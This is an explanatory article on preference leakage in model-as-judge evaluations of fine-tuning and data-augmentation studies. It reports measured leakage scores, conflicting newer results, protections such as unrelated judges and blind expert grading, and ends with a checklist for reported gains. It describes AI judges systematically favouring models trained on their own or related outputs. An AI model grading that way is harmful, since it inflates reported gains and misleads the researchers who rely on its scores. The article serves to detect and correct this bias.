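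Agreement among judges doesn't make them right either. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) compared a model judge's marks with those of a real committee on a Polish legal exam. It reports satisfactory results in preliminary tests, but none of the models passed the exam itself.

### When the judge is related to the generator

Model judges pose a particular risk for augmentation studies. Fine-tuning on generated answers gives a model some of the generator's style, such as its tone and layout. If the judge gives higher scores to that style, the model's score rises even when the content hasn't improved. The baseline hasn't learned the style, so the bias inflates the reported gain. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) named and measured this effect.

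They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of Mistral-7B on each set of answers, then had the three generators judge the copies against each other on general questions. For each pair of copies, they compared the win rate from a copy's own generator with the average of that win rate and the one from the rival's generator:

leakage = (win rate from own generator − average win rate) / average win rate

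The published score is the mean of the two copies' scores. If each generator gives its own copy 62% and the other judge gives that copy 38%, the average for each copy is 50% and the score is (62 − 50)/50, or 24%.

Mistral's score was 23.6% with GPT-4o and Gemini as judges, 16.4% with Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% with GPT-4o and Llama. GPT-4o and Llama may still have been biased, because if both liked the same style, they would agree on the winner and the score would be zero. The measure also can't separate favouritism from an honest difference in standards, because it uses no human judgement.

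The team then varied how closely the judges were related to the generators.

| Relation of judge to generator | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o | 8.9% |
| Earlier series, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o | 2.8% |

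The decline fits the explanation, although the judges in the last row were also much weaker and may have noticed less in general. Leakage rose with the share of generated data in the training set and was highest in the smallest models, which is a problem for the typical medical or legal project. Leakage was lower on questions with one definite answer, such as maths problems.

Style seems to account for part of the effect. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges could hardly tell which answers came from the models they had taught, but a small classifier trained to do so identified the source of 82.4% of them.

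A separate test is better evidence of real bias because it used human preferences. GPT-4 compared answers from models trained on its own output with answers from other models, and its mistakes favoured the related models by 17.8 points. Asking it to reason first reduced this bias to 15.6 points, and adjusting its scores with a separate set of examples reduced it to 7.3. A change to the prompt and a rewording of the answers did not help.

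### Mixed results with newer models

DeShong and colleagues looked for the same bias with models from 2026. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote all their training data, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were among the judges. If Claude favoured its own style, the scores it gave should have risen further above GPT's as the training set grew from 1,000 examples to 3,800. For correctness, the difference between the judges' scores grew from 0.059 to 0.168 with one trained model but shrank from 0.200 to 0.148 with the other. No quality showed the expected increase with both trained models.

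That is weak evidence of fairness, because the team trained each version only once and 1,000 examples may already be enough to pass on a style. Scoring the models before any fine-tuning would have been a more direct test.

Other recent results also conflict. *RankJudge* (2026) tests how well models judge conversations. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the conversations instead of GPT-5.5, Opus rose from 11th place to third and GPT-5.5 fell from second to seventh. The other judges' ranks hardly changed. In *PADMÉ* (2026), one model judged its own output 9.1 points more accurately than other output, another showed no real difference and a third was 15.7 points less accurate on its own, mostly because some items were harder. The bias evidently depends on the models and the task, so a team can't assume a standard correction will work.

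### Protecting the comparison

The simplest protection is to use a judge from a different vendor than the model under test, as *CoEval* (2026) requires. With augmentation, the judge must also be unrelated to the model that generated the training data, because CoEval's rule would still allow a GPT judge to score a Llama model trained on GPT's answers.

The judge used for the final evaluation must also stay out of development. In *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking*, Nahhas, Cai and colleagues (2026) used one judge to produce training scores and another, from a different model family, only for the final evaluation. They did not use the second judge to choose prompts, settings or when to stop training. However, companies rarely disclose whether they trained a model on a rival's output, so judges from different companies may still not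 be independent.

Blind grading by an expert tests the judge directly. For each of 100 questions, an expert compares the answers from before and after augmentation, shown in random order and without the judge's scores. If the expert prefers the augmented model's answer on 60 questions, the Wilson interval for its win rate is 50% to 69%. If the judge chose the augmented model on 85 of the same questions, much of the reported gain probably comes from the judge's bias. Having a second expert grade some of the pairs would show how often experts disagree with each other.

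Multiple-choice questions can be scored without a judge, so they provide another check. In the German law study, open answers improved far more than multiple-choice ones, and the generator and judge both came from the GPT-4 series. Expert grading would therefore be especially useful there.

A team could also train a control model on the generator's answers to unrelated questions, such as cooking questions if the system is meant for law. If this raises the judge's score for legal answers almost as much as training on the legal examples does, the gain in score mostly reflects style.

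### A checklist for a reported gain

1. Convert the percentage into points, then into a number of test questions.
2. Find the score of the same model on real data alone. Check that it beats always giving the most common answer and had the same tuning.
3. Compare the number of training updates. If the augmented model had more, look for a control that repeated the real examples.
4. Count the training runs, and check whether the paper gives their average or the best one.
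5. Find out which questions the team used to choose its settings. They should not be the test questions.
6. Look for a paired interval on the gain, and count the documents or patients behind the test set.
7. Check who wrote the test questions, whether the generator could have seen them, and how well a model does with part of the input hidden.
8. If the score is F1, read 20 answers that improved and look for wrong numbers and missing negations.
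9. If a model graded the answers, find out which model generated the training data. Look for an unrelated judge and a blind expert sample.
10. Compare the final score with that of a current general model without fine-tuning. A real gain over an old baseline may still leave the trained model behind.
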